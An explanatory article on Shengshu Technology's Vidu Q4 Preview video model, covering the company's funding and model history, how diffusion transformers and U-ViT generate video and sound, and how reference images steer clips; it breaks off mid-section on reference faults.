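# Vidu Q4 Preview: Shengshu Technology's AI video model of October 2026

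## Shengshu Technology, the Vidu models and the October 2026 launch

Vidu Q4 Preview is an AI model that produces short videos from pictures, voice recordings and written instructions. Shengshu Technology, a Beijing company that grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University, opened it to creators on 8 October 2026. "Vidu" is the name of the company's family of video models and of the website and app for using them. "Q4" refers to the fourth generation in the Q series, not the fourth quarter of the year.

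The user of a video generation model writes a text prompt describing what the video should show, including any dialogue, and can add pictures and sound recordings. The model then generates a clip, which for Q4 Preview lasts 3 to 16 seconds. To make a longer film, the user has to generate multiple clips and join them in an editing program.

Q4 Preview has two modes, according to *生数科技发布视频生成模型 Vidu Q4 Preview 预览版本，支持 2K、4K 输出* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (IT Home). Image-to-video animates a single picture, guided by a prompt. Reference-to-video makes a new scene from people, objects, places or voices, which the user supplies in up to 15 images and 3 audio clips. The images show what characters, settings and props look like, and the audio helps keep a character's voice the same from clip to clip. The report lists no text-to-video mode, which needs only a prompt,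 although Shengshu's previous model, Q3, has one.

### Resolution, colour depth and price

Users can choose among five picture sizes: 540P, 720P, 1080P, 2K and 4K. The first three names give the height of the picture in pixels, the coloured dots that make up each frame. *新股消息* (2026), a financial news item from 智通财经, lists 540P as 960 by 540 pixels for another Vidu model. Runware, a platform that sells access to many companies' models, lists 720P as 1280 by 720 pixels and 1080P as 1920 by 1080 for the older Vidu 1.5. The names 2K and 4K refer loosely to width. On television screens, 4K usually means 3840 by 2160 pixels, 16 times as many as in a 540P frame. Makers of screens and cameras use 2K for several widths between about 2000 and 2600 pixels.

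A clip is a series of such frames. Runware gives a rate of 24 frames per second for Vidu 1.5. At that rate, a 16-second clip has 384 frames, and the model has to keep a face or a room looking the same in all of them.

Q4 Preview also supports 10-bit colour, which allows 1,024 levels each of red, green and blue in every pixel. Video on the web usually has 8-bit colour, which allows 256. The extra levels are visible mainly in smooth areas such as an evening sky, where 8-bit video can break up into bands, and they give an editor more room to adjust colours afterwards.

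A video with high resolution and colour depth can still contain errors such as badly drawn hands. A 4K file may also be a smaller picture enlarged by a second model. IT之家 lists the formats but doesn't explain how Shengshu produces the largest ones.

The introductory price starts at 0.09 yuan, or about 1.3 US cents, per second of video. 爱范儿's *我用Vidu Q4 Preview把奥特曼和Dario凑成男团，跳起了APT* (2026), a hands-on test by the technology site ifanr, describes trial clips priced in fen (hundredths of a yuan) and high-definition versions priced in jiao (tenths). Resellers set their own rates, and RunningHub, a platform for AI creative tools, offered 540P clips from 0.03 yuan per second, a third of Shengshu's starting price, according to 看点时报's *Vidu Q4 Preview来了！RunningHub首发上线，3分/秒起* (2026). According to the launch text in 中金在线's *Vidu Q4 Preview 发布* (2026), on a Chinese finance portal, the same budget buys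 about five times as much video under comparable settings, but the text does not name the model or price used for the comparison.

### What Shengshu means by a preview

Shengshu calls Q4 Preview the first preview version of Q4 for creators. It wants people to use the model in real projects early and plans to improve the final version with their feedback, 中金在线 reports. According to 爱范儿, real use should expose the model's problems before the full release. The preview is an ordinary paid product, but its behaviour may still change, so test results from October may not hold for the final Q4. In mid-November, DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* still tested the preview, comparing it with Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0 and Wan 3.0.

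Shengshu launched Vidu Q4 Preview on 8 October 2026, the date given by both 中金在线 and DoNews. 爱范儿 published its test of the model, with a link to the public website, at 5 p.m. that day. IT之家 (IT Home) reported two days later that Shengshu had "now" released the model, but gave no release date.

Much of the other launch information comes from texts close to the company. The article in 中金在线 reads like promotional copy, and the one in 看点时报 advertises a reseller. 爱范儿 had access before the launch and gave its readers an invitation code worth 500 credits on the Vidu site. These texts agree on the specifications, but they probably draw on the same press material, so their agreement is weak evidence that the specifications are correct. Any user can check the limit of 15 images in a minute, but Shengshu's main selling points are harder to check. The company markets Q4 Preview as a "high-expressiveness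 flagship model" and says it has improved the characters' acting, the camera work and complex effects such as explosions and smoke.

### The company and its investors

Shengshu was founded in March 2023. According to *34亿元！生数科技B+轮融资创纪录* (刘, 2026), its founder and chief scientist is Jun Zhu, a machine learning researcher who studied computer science at Tsinghua and is deputy dean of the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Fan Bao, the co-founder and chief technology officer, did his doctorate under Zhu. *生数科技拟赴港IPO募资或超5亿美元* (钟, 2026) reports that the AI firm RealAI, the payments group Ant and Baidu's venture capital arm incubated the company. *ShengShu Launches New Generative AI Video Model to Rival OpenAI's Sora* (Zhang, 2025) attributes the founding to researchers at a different Tsinghua body, the Institute for AI Industry Research. The Institute for Artificial Intelligence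 is the likelier origin, because Zhu is its deputy dean and the press release on the first Vidu, distributed by Publicnow (2024), also names it.

In September 2022, before Shengshu was founded, the group presented U-ViT, the neural network design on which the company later built Vidu. Yihang Luo, who joined as chief executive in March 2025, brought commercial experience from running AI application products at Volcano Engine, the cloud business of ByteDance, whose Seedance models now compete with Vidu. By the company's count, Vidu had 30 million users by October 2025, and they had generated more than 400 million videos.

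Investors put close to 6 billion yuan into Shengshu between February and July 2026. 钟 counts eight funding rounds since the company's founding, three of them in those months, so the other five took place by the end of 2025.

Shengshu's first funding round of 2026, a Series A+ in February, raised more than 600 million yuan. 钟 names Link-X Capital as the lead investor, while Chowdhry, in *ShengShu Technology*, names Link-X and Zhongguancun Science City as joint leads. The new investors included Wondershare, which makes video editing software, and Visual China Group, which licenses stock pictures. Both have a commercial interest in generated video.

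Alibaba Cloud led the Series B in April, which Reuters reported as 2 billion yuan, about $293 million. *Chinese AI Startup ShengShu Bags USD293 Million in Alibaba Cloud-Led Fundraiser* (Dou, 2026) gives the amount as "nearly" 2 billion yuan and lists the China Internet Investment Fund, a state fund, among the participants. The round valued Shengshu at more than $2 billion. On 6 July the company announced a further $500 million, or about 3.4 billion yuan, in a Series B+. The three amounts add up to roughly 6 billion yuan.

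The funding totals are a poor guide to how much Shengshu spends on Vidu, because the money is only partly for video. Reuters reported that Shengshu told investors in April it would use the funds to develop a "general world model", and gave no date for a commercial version. A world model learns to predict how a scene will change, including in response to an action. The company argues that a model trained on large amounts of video learns patterns of space, motion and cause that a robot also needs. It released a model for controlling robots, Motubrain, in April 2026, and 刘 introduces Shengshu as a world model company with Vidu as its product for the digital side.

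The company has also prepared for a stock market listing, converting itself into a joint-stock company on 30 March 2026. In August, 智通财经 relayed a report that Shengshu was considering a Hong Kong listing, possibly in 2027, to raise more than $500 million, and was working with the investment banks CICC and CITIC Securities. Shengshu and both banks declined to comment.

Even with these sums, Shengshu is much smaller than its largest Chinese rival. DoNews reports that Kling AI, the video business of the short-video company Kuaishou, closed a 19.8 billion yuan funding round in early November 2026 at a valuation of about $18 billion. Kling 4.0 became generally available on 15 October, one week after Q4 Preview.

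### The sequence of models

Shengshu has released several video models a year. The dates for Q2 and Q3 below come from Vidu's change log for developers who use its models in their own software. S2 is the least documented release. 站长之家's *生数科技重磅发布 Vidu Q4 预览版 支持 4K 输出* links to a mid-September 2026 news digest whose headline mentions it.

| Model | Date | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Vidu | April 2024 | First model; text-to-video, with clips of up to 16 seconds at 1080p announced |
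| Vidu 1.5 | Late 2024 | Several characters keep their appearance within a scene |
| Vidu 2.0 | Early 2025 | Generates a clip in about 10 seconds |
| Vidu Q1 | By July 2025 | Sound; from July, up to seven reference images |
| Vidu Q2 | September 2025 | Emphasis on facial expression; reference-to-video from October |
| Vidu Q3 | January 2026 | Picture and sound in one output, up to 16 seconds; reference-to-video from April |
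| Vidu S1 | July 2026 | Live video conversation with a generated character |
| Vidu S2 | September 2026 | Second model of the S series |
| Vidu Q4 Preview | October 2026 | 2K and 4K output; up to 15 reference images and 3 reference audio clips |

Q-series models such as Q4 process a request and then deliver a finished clip, which suits makers of short dramas. S1, from the S series, generates video continuously while the user talks to it, which suits live virtual hosts. A spoken instruction can change what the character on the screen does next, and the session has no fixed end. S1 produces video in real time at 540P, normally at 25 frames per second and at most at 42, according to 智通财经.

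Q4 Preview has the same maximum clip length as Q3, 16 seconds. Shengshu announced 16-second clips for the first Vidu in April 2024, but customers could not make them until Q3. Vidu 1.5 made clips of 4 seconds, or 8 seconds at 720p only, according to Runware. Q2 gained 9- and 10-second clips in November 2025. Cloudflare's *q3 pro* lists limits of 16 seconds and 1080p for Q3 Pro, so the 2K and 4K settings in Q4 Preview appear to be new.

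Vidu also gained sound in stages. ShengShu Technology's *Vidu Showcases "China Speed" in Advancing AI Video Into Production* (2026), a press release, presents Q3 as the industry's first long-form model to generate audio and video together. The claim depends on the word "long-form", because Vidu's own change log records direct output of audio and video for Q2 on 13 November 2025, eleven weeks before the press release, and Google's Veo 3.1 was already producing expressive speech in October 2025. Q3 added length and range. MarTech Series, which carried the company's April 2026 release, lists 16 seconds of synchronised sound, several shots within one clip, music, sound effects and dialogue in more than one language. Vidu models could therefore do most of this before Q4 Preview.

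The maximum number of reference images had not changed before Q4. ShengShu Technology's *Vidu Q1 Model Update Unveils Multi-Reference Feature* (2025) gives a maximum of seven for Q1 in July 2025, and ShengShu Technology's *Vidu Launches Q2 "Reference-to-Video", Pioneering a New Era of High Consistency* (2025) gives the same number for Q2 that October. Q4's limit of fifteen is slightly more than double that, enough for a scene with four views of each of three characters and three pictures of the room.

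Shengshu's emphasis on acting also predates Q4. When the company launched reference-to-video for Q2, Luo described the goal as "teaching AI to perform and express emotion". Zhang describes a trial from that time in which Q2 generated an angry exchange between a Chinese chairman and an American chief executive. The lips matched the words in both languages and the faces looked convincingly angry, but the voices sounded rather flat, and Veo 3.1 produced better ones.

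## How a diffusion transformer generates video and sound

Shengshu does not appear to have published a technical report on Vidu Q4 Preview, so the model's architecture, training data and number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a neural network) are unknown. Research on the first Vidu and on rival models shows how this kind of system works, but Q4 may differ from all of them. TechIntelPro, a trade site, lists U-ViT, the network design behind the first Vidu, among the foundations of Q3, but it is unclear whether Q4 still uses it.

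U-ViT is a diffusion transformer. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and it generates something new by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. In a diffusion transformer, a transformer removes the noise. A transformer is a neural network that handles data as a list of tokens, which are small blocks of compressed video, sound or text. An operation called attention lets each token draw on all the others. *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes diffusion transformers as one of the dominant designs.

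Suppose a user requests a 16-second clip at 720P with this prompt: a woman in a red coat opens the door of a café, sees an old friend and says, "You came back."

### Compressing the video

Each of the clip's 384 frames has 1280 by 720 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so the whole clip contains just over a billion numbers. Many of them are redundant, since neighbouring pixels tend to look alike and little changes from one frame to the next.

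Developers therefore first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder turns a video into a much smaller block of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder turns the latent back into a video. Training adjusts both networks until the decoder's output closely matches the original. The diffusion model then works only with latents, as nearly all large image and video generators now do.

*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) used such an autoencoder for still images. It reduced an image of 256 by 256 pixels to a grid of 32 by 32 positions with four numbers each, which is 1/48 as many numbers as the original. A video autoencoder also compresses time. The one in Wan2.2, an open model from Alibaba, divides height and width by 16 and the number of frames by 4, according to *Ovi* (Low, Wang and Katyal, 2025). At that rate, the café clip would become a grid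 of 80 by 45 positions in 96 time slices, or 345,600 in all. Each position would hold a short list of numbers describing a block of 16 by 16 pixels over four frames.

The compression loses some detail. If the latent does not preserve the lettering on a café menu, the decoder can only produce something that resembles lettering, however good the transformer is.

Many video autoencoders give the first frame its own slice. Ovi, a model built by Low and colleagues at Character AI, makes clips of 121 frames, which correspond to 31 slices, one for the first frame and 30 for the other 120. A still picture is then a video with one slice, so a model can train on pictures and videos together. This also suits image-to-video, where developers often fix the user's picture as the first frame.

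### Learning to predict noise

For each training example, the developers' software encodes a real clip as a latent and mixes it with random noise:

x_t = α_t · x_0 + σ_t · ε

Here x_0 is the clean latent, and ε (epsilon) is noise of the same size, with values drawn at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The time step t sets the noise level and is unrelated to the clip's running time. As t rises, the weight α_t falls from about 1 to about 0 and the weight σ_t rises from about 0 to about 1, so the mixture x_t goes from almost clean to almost pure noise. Peebles and Xie used 1,000 time steps, with weights whose squares add up to 1.

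For example, if a clean value is 1.5, the noise is −0.5, and their weights are 0.6 and 0.8, the noisy value is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.5. The network receives this 0.5 along with all the other noisy values, and the correct output for it is the noise, −0.5.

The following quantity, the loss, measures how far the network is from the correct outputs:

E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

ε_θ(x_t, t, c) is the network's prediction of the noise, where θ (theta) stands for the network's parameters and c for the condition, which is the clip's caption and any other guiding input. The double bars and the square mean that the software squares each difference between the true noise and the prediction, then adds up the squares. E stands for the average over many random choices of clip, noise and time step. Training gradually changes θ to make this average smaller.

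The network has to learn about faces, doors and coats even though the formula has no terms for them. It can separate noise from a half-obscured face only if its parameters encode what faces look like and how they move. Because the caption is part of the input, the network also learns which words go with which images.

The captions therefore limit what a prompt can control. A model whose training captions never mention camera movement is unlikely to learn what "the camera pans left" means. *Vidu* (2024), the company's paper on its first video model, explains that there were too many videos to label by hand, so the researchers trained a separate model to caption them all. A model that also generates sound needs fuller captions. *LTX-2* (HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model from Lightricks whose training captions cover camera motion, lighting, music and background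 noise. They also transcribe the dialogue and identify each speaker's language and accent.

Many recent models, including Ovi and LTX-2, use a variant called flow matching. It sets the weights to α_t = 1 − t and σ_t = t, with t between 0 and 1, and the network predicts the difference x_0 − ε instead of the noise alone. Generation requires an estimate of the clean latent, which the software can compute from the noisy latent and either kind of prediction.

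### From noise to a finished clip

A language network first converts the café prompt into numbers that the transformer can use. The first Vidu rewrote the prompt before this step to make it closer to its training captions. After the conversion, the software fills a latent of the right size with random noise and sets t to its maximum.

From here, training runs in reverse. The transformer predicts the noise, and the software computes an estimate of the clean latent:

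x̂_0 = (x_t − σ_t · ε_θ) / α_t

With the numbers from the earlier example and a perfect prediction, this gives (0.5 + 0.4) / 0.6 = 1.5, the original value. Real predictions are far from perfect at the start, because almost pure noise could have come from many different clips. The prediction with the smallest average error is a blurred mixture of those clips.

The software therefore moves only a short way towards the estimate. It combines x̂_0 with the predicted noise ε_θ at a slightly lower noise level s, giving x_s = α_s · x̂_0 + σ_s · ε_θ, and runs the transformer again on x_s. Some methods also add a little new noise at each step. Peebles and Xie used 250 steps per image in their tests, while commercial services use techniques that need far fewer.

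Early steps tend to settle the broad layout, such as where the door is and when the woman enters. Later steps add the weave of the coat and the reflections in the window. Attention connects tokens from the whole clip, so the coat in second 2 and the coat in second 14 are generated together. This helps keep the coat consistent but does not guarantee it. The same prompt with new starting noise produces a different clip, so users who dislike a result can try again.

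Most systems also strengthen the influence of the prompt with a method called classifier-free guidance. During training, the software drops the caption from some examples, so the network learns to predict noise with and without one. During generation, it makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, ∅) + s · (ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅))

Here ∅ is an empty prompt and s is the guidance strength. At s = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Higher values push the clip towards features the prompt makes more likely, such as the red of the coat. The second prediction adds computation to each step.

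After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into frames. Higher resolutions may take more than one stage. LTX-2 first generates video at about half a million pixels per frame, roughly Q4's smallest setting, 540P. A second network then enlarges the latent, and the main model refines it in overlapping tiles to reach 1080p. Q4 could produce its 2K and 4K clips in a similar way, but Shengshu has not said so.

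### U-ViT and its long skip connections

In early 2022 the standard network for image diffusion was the U-Net, a convolutional network, which examines a picture through small windows. It shrinks the picture in stages and then enlarges it again, with direct connections between stages of the same size. In *All are Worth Words* (2022), Fan Bao, Jun Zhu and five colleagues replaced the U-Net with a transformer they called U-ViT. The name combines U-Net with ViT, short for vision transformer, an earlier kind of transformer that treats a picture as a grid of patches.

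U-ViT turns every input into tokens. Each patch of the noisy latent becomes one token, the time step becomes another, and the condition provides the rest. With patches of 2 by 2 positions, a latent of 32 by 32 positions gives 256 picture tokens. Adding one token for the time step and one for a class label such as "golden retriever" brings the total to 258. All the tokens go through the same layers and exchange information by attention, so the network needs no special layers for the prompt.

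The designers kept the U-Net's direct connections, called long skip connections. Predicting noise requires exact information about each small part of the input, and this can fade as data pass through many layers. A long skip carries the output of an early layer straight to a late one, linking the first layer to the last, the second to the second-last, and so on towards the middle. The network places this output beside the values arriving from the preceding layer and reduces the two sets to the original width with a single matrix multiplication. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) identifies this as the only operation in U-ViT that the rival design by Peebles and Xie lacks.

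Researchers in this field usually measure results by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. A lower score is better. U-ViT scored 2.29 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels, and 5.48 for pictures generated from captions in the MS-COCO collection. In a workshop version of the paper, Bao, Li and colleagues described the results more modestly as competitive with the best U-Nets, for a similar number of parameters and amount of computation.

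Image quality fell clearly when the researchers removed the long skips, which they called crucial. Later work suggests that these connections are useful but not indispensable. Peebles and Xie reached an FID of 2.27 on the same ImageNet test without long skips, which shows that a transformer can do without them. The difference from 2.29 is not a real lead, since they note that small differences in implementation can shift the score. *Simpler Diffusion (SiD2)* (2024) found that large models performed as well or better with most skips removed, while small ones did slightly worse. Its network is also called U-ViT but has stages that shrink and enlarge the picture, so the finding may not apply to the original U-ViT. Long skips are still in use. For *i1* (2026), a fully open recipe for text-to-image models, researchers tried several other connection patterns and found none that consistently beat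 the original.

The two designs also differ in how they tell the network the noise level. The U-ViT team found that a time token worked better than adaptive layer normalisation, which uses the time step to rescale the values in each layer. Peebles and Xie found the opposite. After 400,000 training steps, their best version of the rescaling method had an FID almost half that of the version with extra tokens. In their best version, each layer initially passes its input through unchanged. They found that this starting point mattered a great deal, and it may explain much of the disagreement between the two teams.

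### The claim to have been first

In its Vidu Q2 release, as carried by Content Engine LLC, Shengshu calls U-ViT "the world's first Diffusion–Transformer hybrid model" and says it came before the Diffusion Transformer (DiT), which Shengshu says leading competitors use. That order is correct, since Bao and colleagues submitted their U-ViT paper on 25 September 2022 and Peebles and Xie published their DiT design that December.

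The claim to a world first is wrong. Yang, Shih and colleagues (2022) presented GenViT in *Your ViT is Secretly a Hybrid Discriminative-Generative Diffusion Model* on 16 August 2022, almost six weeks before U-ViT. GenViT is a diffusion model that uses a single vision transformer in place of the U-Net. They also believed they were the first, and *All are Worth Words* cites their paper. Peebles and Xie point to a still earlier case, OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, released in April 2022. It used a diffusion model with a transformer to generate a compact numerical summary of an image, and another network then produced the pixels.

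GenViT's pictures were poor. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, it had an FID of 20.2, against 3.17 for an established diffusion model with a U-Net. Yang and colleagues wrote that it could not generate realistic images of complex, high-resolution scenes. The stronger claim for Bao and Zhu's team is that its diffusion transformer could match good U-Nets and came about three months before DiT.

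Peebles and Xie's main contribution was a systematic comparison of twelve versions of DiT, which showed that the more computation a version used per image, the lower its FID. The extra computation could come from a larger network or from smaller patches, since halving the width of a patch gives four times as many tokens. This result gave developers reason to expect that larger transformers would also produce better video.

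### The 2024 paper on the first Vidu

Shengshu's researchers extended U-ViT from pictures to video in the 2024 paper. An autoencoder compresses the video in space and time into a latent, which U-ViT cuts into three-dimensional patches, each covering a small area over a short time. Everything else works as in the image model. A transformer accepts lists of different lengths, so the team could train on videos of many lengths, and the finished model could generate anything from a single image to a 16-second 1080p clip in one generation. Earlier video diffusion models, most of which used U-Nets, typically made clips of a fixed length of about four seconds.

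The paper's example clips show cuts, zooms, moody lighting and emotional expressions. One prompt describes a couple about to divorce who sit awkwardly in a waiting room. Shengshu advertises much the same capabilities for Q4. In a few initial experiments at a lower resolution, the model generated video that followed a drawn outline or continued from given frames. The team also trained the model to show a particular dog, using a handful of photographs.

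The evidence for Vidu's quality is thin because the researchers chose the examples themselves and reported no benchmark or viewer scores. To compare Vidu with OpenAI's Sora, which was not yet open to the public, they ran two of OpenAI's published prompts through Vidu and printed the frames side by side. They called the results comparable "to some extent" in the body of the paper and "on par with Sora" in the conclusion. The Decoder, a technology news site, judged at the time that Vidu fell short of Sora's first demonstration.

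The paper also omits the number of parameters, the size and origin of the training data, and the computing power used, all of which another team would need to repeat the work. The model generated video without sound, and the paper reports occasional flaws in detail and interactions between subjects that break the laws of physics. The researchers expected a larger model to fix these problems.

### Generating sound and picture together

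Users set much of the timing themselves in Vidu's first sound tools. TechNode's *ShengShu rolls out Vidu Q1* (2025) reports that Q1 generated background music and sound effects from text and let the user set the moment of each sound with a timestamp. Timestamps work for a sound like a door closing three seconds into a clip, but speech is much harder to time because viewers notice when lips and syllables are out of sync by a fraction of a second.

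Another approach is to generate a silent clip and then give it to a second model that adds matching sound. In the café scene, the video model would generate the woman's mouth movements without any speech to follow. The sound model would then have to fit "You came back" to those movements, even if the mouth closes too early or makes the wrong shapes.

Generating the speech first solves that problem because the lips can follow a finished recording, and many talking-head systems work this way. But HaCohen and colleagues point out that echo and the sounds of objects depend on the room and what happens in it, neither of which exists yet when the sound is generated first. Generating video from audio is also harder than the reverse because a single soundtrack fits many different videos, according to the survey *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing* (2026).

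In joint generation, the sound and the picture both start as noise and become clearer together. The shape of the mouth and the exact timing of the syllables are both vague at first, and each can adjust to the other at every step. The survey traces the idea back at least to MM-Diffusion, a 2023 model with two linked U-Nets. *One Transformer Fits All Distributions in Multi-Modal Diffusion at Scale* (Bao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), one of the two sources the first Vidu paper cites for U-ViT, addresses a related problem. Its model, UniDiffuser, uses a single transformer to predict the noise in a picture and a text at once, with a separate time step for each. It can illustrate a text by starting with clean text and a picture that is pure noise, or generate a matching pair by starting with noise for both.

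Ovi is the best documented of the newer models that do this with sound and video. It has two transformers of the same shape, one for the picture and one for the sound, each with about 5 billion parameters. The software converts a sound recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment, and the sound's own autoencoder compresses the chart into a row of tokens. In each of its 30 layers, each transformer applies attention among its own tokens, then to the prompt, and then to the other transformer's tokens.

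To get lip movements right, the model has to match each sound to its moment in the picture. A five-second clip in Ovi has 31 video slices but 157 sound tokens, so the same position number refers to different times in each. Low and colleagues multiply the position of each sound token by 31/157, or about 0.197. Sound token 100, a little over three seconds into the clip, then lines up with about video slice 20. Both transformers also share the same time step t, which keeps the sound and picture at about the same stage of noise removal.

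The team first trained the sound transformer on hundreds of thousands of hours of audio, mostly speech, while the video transformer started as a copy of Wan2.2. They then joined the two and trained mainly the attention layers on clips with both sound and picture. Beforehand, they used a detection program to remove speech clips in which lips and voice were more than three frames apart. According to Low and colleagues, even a small amount of badly synchronised material can harm the result. The model learns to match lip movements to speech without a special term in the loss, because accurate sound helps it predict the noise in the picture, and vice versa.

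LTX-2 has a similar design, but its two parts differ in size, with 14 billion parameters for the picture and 5 billion for the sound. Sound needs less capacity because it contains much less information. One sound token covers a twenty-fifth of a second, so 16 seconds of sound require only 400 tokens. When the two parts exchange information, the model compares positions in time but ignores positions in space, which directs attention to events that happen at the same moment. HaCohen and colleagues also extended guidance to the link between sound and picture, so the model predicts the noise with and without information from the other part and exaggerates the difference.

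Sound and picture can also share one transformer. *JavisDiT++* (2026) describes a small model of this type, built from a version of Wan with 1.3 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 780,000 captioned sound recordings and then on 330,000 captioned videos with sound. ByteDance gives fewer details in *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), its report on an earlier version of one of Vidu's main competitors. That model has two branches and a module that joins them, but the report omits their sizes.

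### How well joint generation works

The case for joint generation rests more on how the models work than on direct tests. In a blind comparison, 50 people clearly preferred Ovi to two other open models for picture, sound and synchronisation. Film professionals who worked with ByteDance rated the lip movements of Seedance 1.5 pro above those of Google's Veo 3.1 and Kuaishou's Kling 2.6. The competitors in both tests also generate sound with the picture, so neither test compares joint generation with adding sound afterwards. LTX-2 offers more relevant evidence, as HaCohen and colleagues observed that synchronisation improved when they strengthened the guidance between sound and picture, though they published no figures. In Ovi, maps of the attention between the sound and picture parts of the model show that speech tokens draw mainly on the area around the mouth.

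Joint training can also reduce picture quality. Ovi's was slightly below that of Wan2.2, the silent model it started from, probably because the videos with suitable sound covered a narrower range than Wan's original training data.

Good timing does not mean that the sound and picture show the same thing. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Co-Generation*, tested this with prompts that leave a detail open. "A person is playing a musical instrument" allows a guitar or a violin, and a well-coordinated model should choose the same one for the ear and the eye. They defined the probability of such agreement as

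J(c) = Pr(z^a = z^v | c)

where c is the prompt, z^a is the choice in the audio and z^v the choice in the video. Some agreement occurs by luck. If a model picked a guitar half the time and a violin half the time, independently for sound and picture, the two would still match in half of the clips. The researchers therefore also paired the sound of one clip with the picture of another from the same prompt, and used the agreement in these shuffled pairs as a baseline.

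Researchers generated 100 clips per prompt with LTX-2, its successor LTX-2.3, JavisDiT and JavisDiT++. Sound and picture matched well when the prompt named the instrument, and less well when it named only a group, such as string instruments. When the prompt said just "musical instrument", they matched hardly more often in most models than in shuffled pairs of sound and picture. Much of the apparent coordination therefore came from the prompt, which the sound and video parts of each model both received.

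Jung and colleagues switched off the attention linking each model's sound and picture parts to see how much it contributes. Agreement between sound and picture fell sharply in the two LTX models, slightly in JavisDiT and barely at all in JavisDiT++, so a model can have this link but make little use of it. The team also tried additional training on two models, pushing each part's internal values towards a description of both the sound and the picture. This improved agreement in both models.

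These experiments concern what the sound and picture depict, so they do not contradict the good results for lip movements. They also cover only open models. They suggest that, with any such system, it helps to name the source of each sound and describe each voice in the prompt. Q4 also accepts a reference recording, which may serve the same purpose as describing a voice.

Scenes with several speakers remain difficult. HaCohen and colleagues report that LTX-2 sometimes gives a line to the wrong character, so in the café the friend might say "You came back". They also found that clips longer than about 20 seconds tend to lose synchronisation or drift from the original scene. Q4's 16-second limit is below that length, but the model could still give lines to the wrong character in two-person dialogues. Shengshu has not said whether one network produces both sound and picture in Q4. The presence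 of a soundtrack does not show that one does, because a service can run two models in sequence and deliver their output together.

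## Steering a clip with reference images and voices

The café prompt asks for a woman in a red coat. Each run starts from new noise, so it can produce a different woman. A serial needs the same woman in dozens of clips. Both of Q4 Preview's modes use reference images to keep her the same, but in different ways.

In image-to-video, the user supplies a picture and the model generates what follows. If the picture is a photograph of the woman with her hand on the café door, the clip normally opens on that photograph, with the same framing, light and pose. One way to do this, described in *BindWeave* (2025), is to attach the picture's latent to the noisy video latent position by position, so that each token carries extra numbers describing the picture. Some Vidu models also accept a closing picture. Vidu's developer overview, *GETTING STARTED*, lists a Q3 mode in which the user supplies the first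 and last frames and the model generates the motion between them.

Using a picture as the first frame gives the user close control of the opening, but everything afterwards has to follow from it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *RefAlign* that the picture restricts how varied the results can be. A studio portrait against a grey wall makes a poor first frame for the café scene, because the clip would start in the studio.

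In reference-to-video, the same portrait need not appear as a frame. The model has to take the woman's face from it, leave out the wall, the pose and the studio lighting, and show the face from new angles in a new room. Most of the typical faults arise when the model separates the person from the rest of the picture.

### Adding the pictures' tokens to the sequence

Shengshu has not disclosed how Q4 Preview uses its references. Published systems usually add the pictures' tokens to the video's, give the video tokens separate access to a description of the pictures, or reduce each face to a compact code. Many combine these methods.

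Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MSR*, give a detailed account of the token method, which they built on Lightricks' LTX models. Their software repeats each picture for 25 frames to make a motionless clip, encodes each of these clips separately and puts the resulting tokens in front of the noisy video tokens:

X_σ = [R_1; R_2; …; R_K; z_σ]

R_1 to R_K are the tokens of the K reference pictures, and z_σ are the video tokens at noise level σ. The software marks the reference tokens as noise-free. During training, the loss counts errors only in the video tokens, so the model never has to reproduce the references. Through attention, a token covering the woman's cheek in second 9 can use information directly from the tokens of her portrait. Fine details such as a scar or a woven pattern can survive because the reference tokens contain everything the autoencoder preserved.

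The transformer still needs a way to distinguish the pictures from the video and from one another. Transformers of this kind give every token coordinates for time, height and width, and developers shift the coordinates of the references. *Kaleido* (2025) moves them beyond the video frame's greatest height and width. MSR moves them in time. With three pictures and 25 frames per second, the shifts are −0.12, −0.08 and −0.04 seconds. MSR also adds a learned tag that indicates only the picture's number, so the prompt has to explain whether picture 2 shows a person or a room. *Aura* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a system from Tencent, instead uses tags for humans, objects and scenes, and gives each category its own region of coordinates.

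*MV-S2V* (2026) compared three ways of assigning these coordinate labels and found that shifting them in time kept subjects most consistent. With the other two, objects lost their shape and the video's content changed abruptly.

Each added picture also adds tokens. The 16-second café clip had 96 time slices. If each reference takes up one slice of the same size, fifteen references raise the total to 111, or 16% more tokens. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, so it rises by about a third. *RefCompose* (2026), a paper on still images, reports that references interfere with one another more as their number grows. Its solution is to arrange them all on one canvas of fixed size, which keeps the amount of computation constant but leaves less room for each picture.

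### Separate attention and identity embeddings

A system can also pass the pictures through a network that interprets them. BindWeave uses Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images, to process the prompt and the references together. The video tokens then use its output in a separate attention step. This helps with prompts such as "the woman in the red coat takes the teapot from her friend", where the model must match each phrase to the right picture. The output captures what the pictures show better than their exact texture, so BindWeave also uses the pictures' latents for detail.

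Zhou and colleagues also combine a language model with reference tokens. With only an ordinary text encoder, identities drifted in scenes with several subjects. The system followed prompts less well and produced worse motion with only the language model, so they kept both. According to Wang and colleagues, a large language model of this kind adds substantially to the computation for each clip.

An identity embedding is a short list of numbers that stays nearly the same across photographs of one person. Ingredients, a 2025 system that Li and colleagues summarise, extracts faces from the references, converts them into a form the video transformer can use, and uses a routing step to keep several people distinct. An embedding that describes only a face largely leaves out the pose and background, so the model has less to copy by mistake, but it also cannot carry over a coat, a room or a teapot.

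### Copied, blended and missing references

Researchers call the most common fault of strong reference conditioning "copy-paste". The woman looks right, but she keeps the stiff pose and expression of her portrait, sometimes with part of the grey wall behind her. Reference tokens make this likely because they contain the whole picture. Zhou and colleagues explain that if developers weaken the tokens' influence, the face looks less like the reference.

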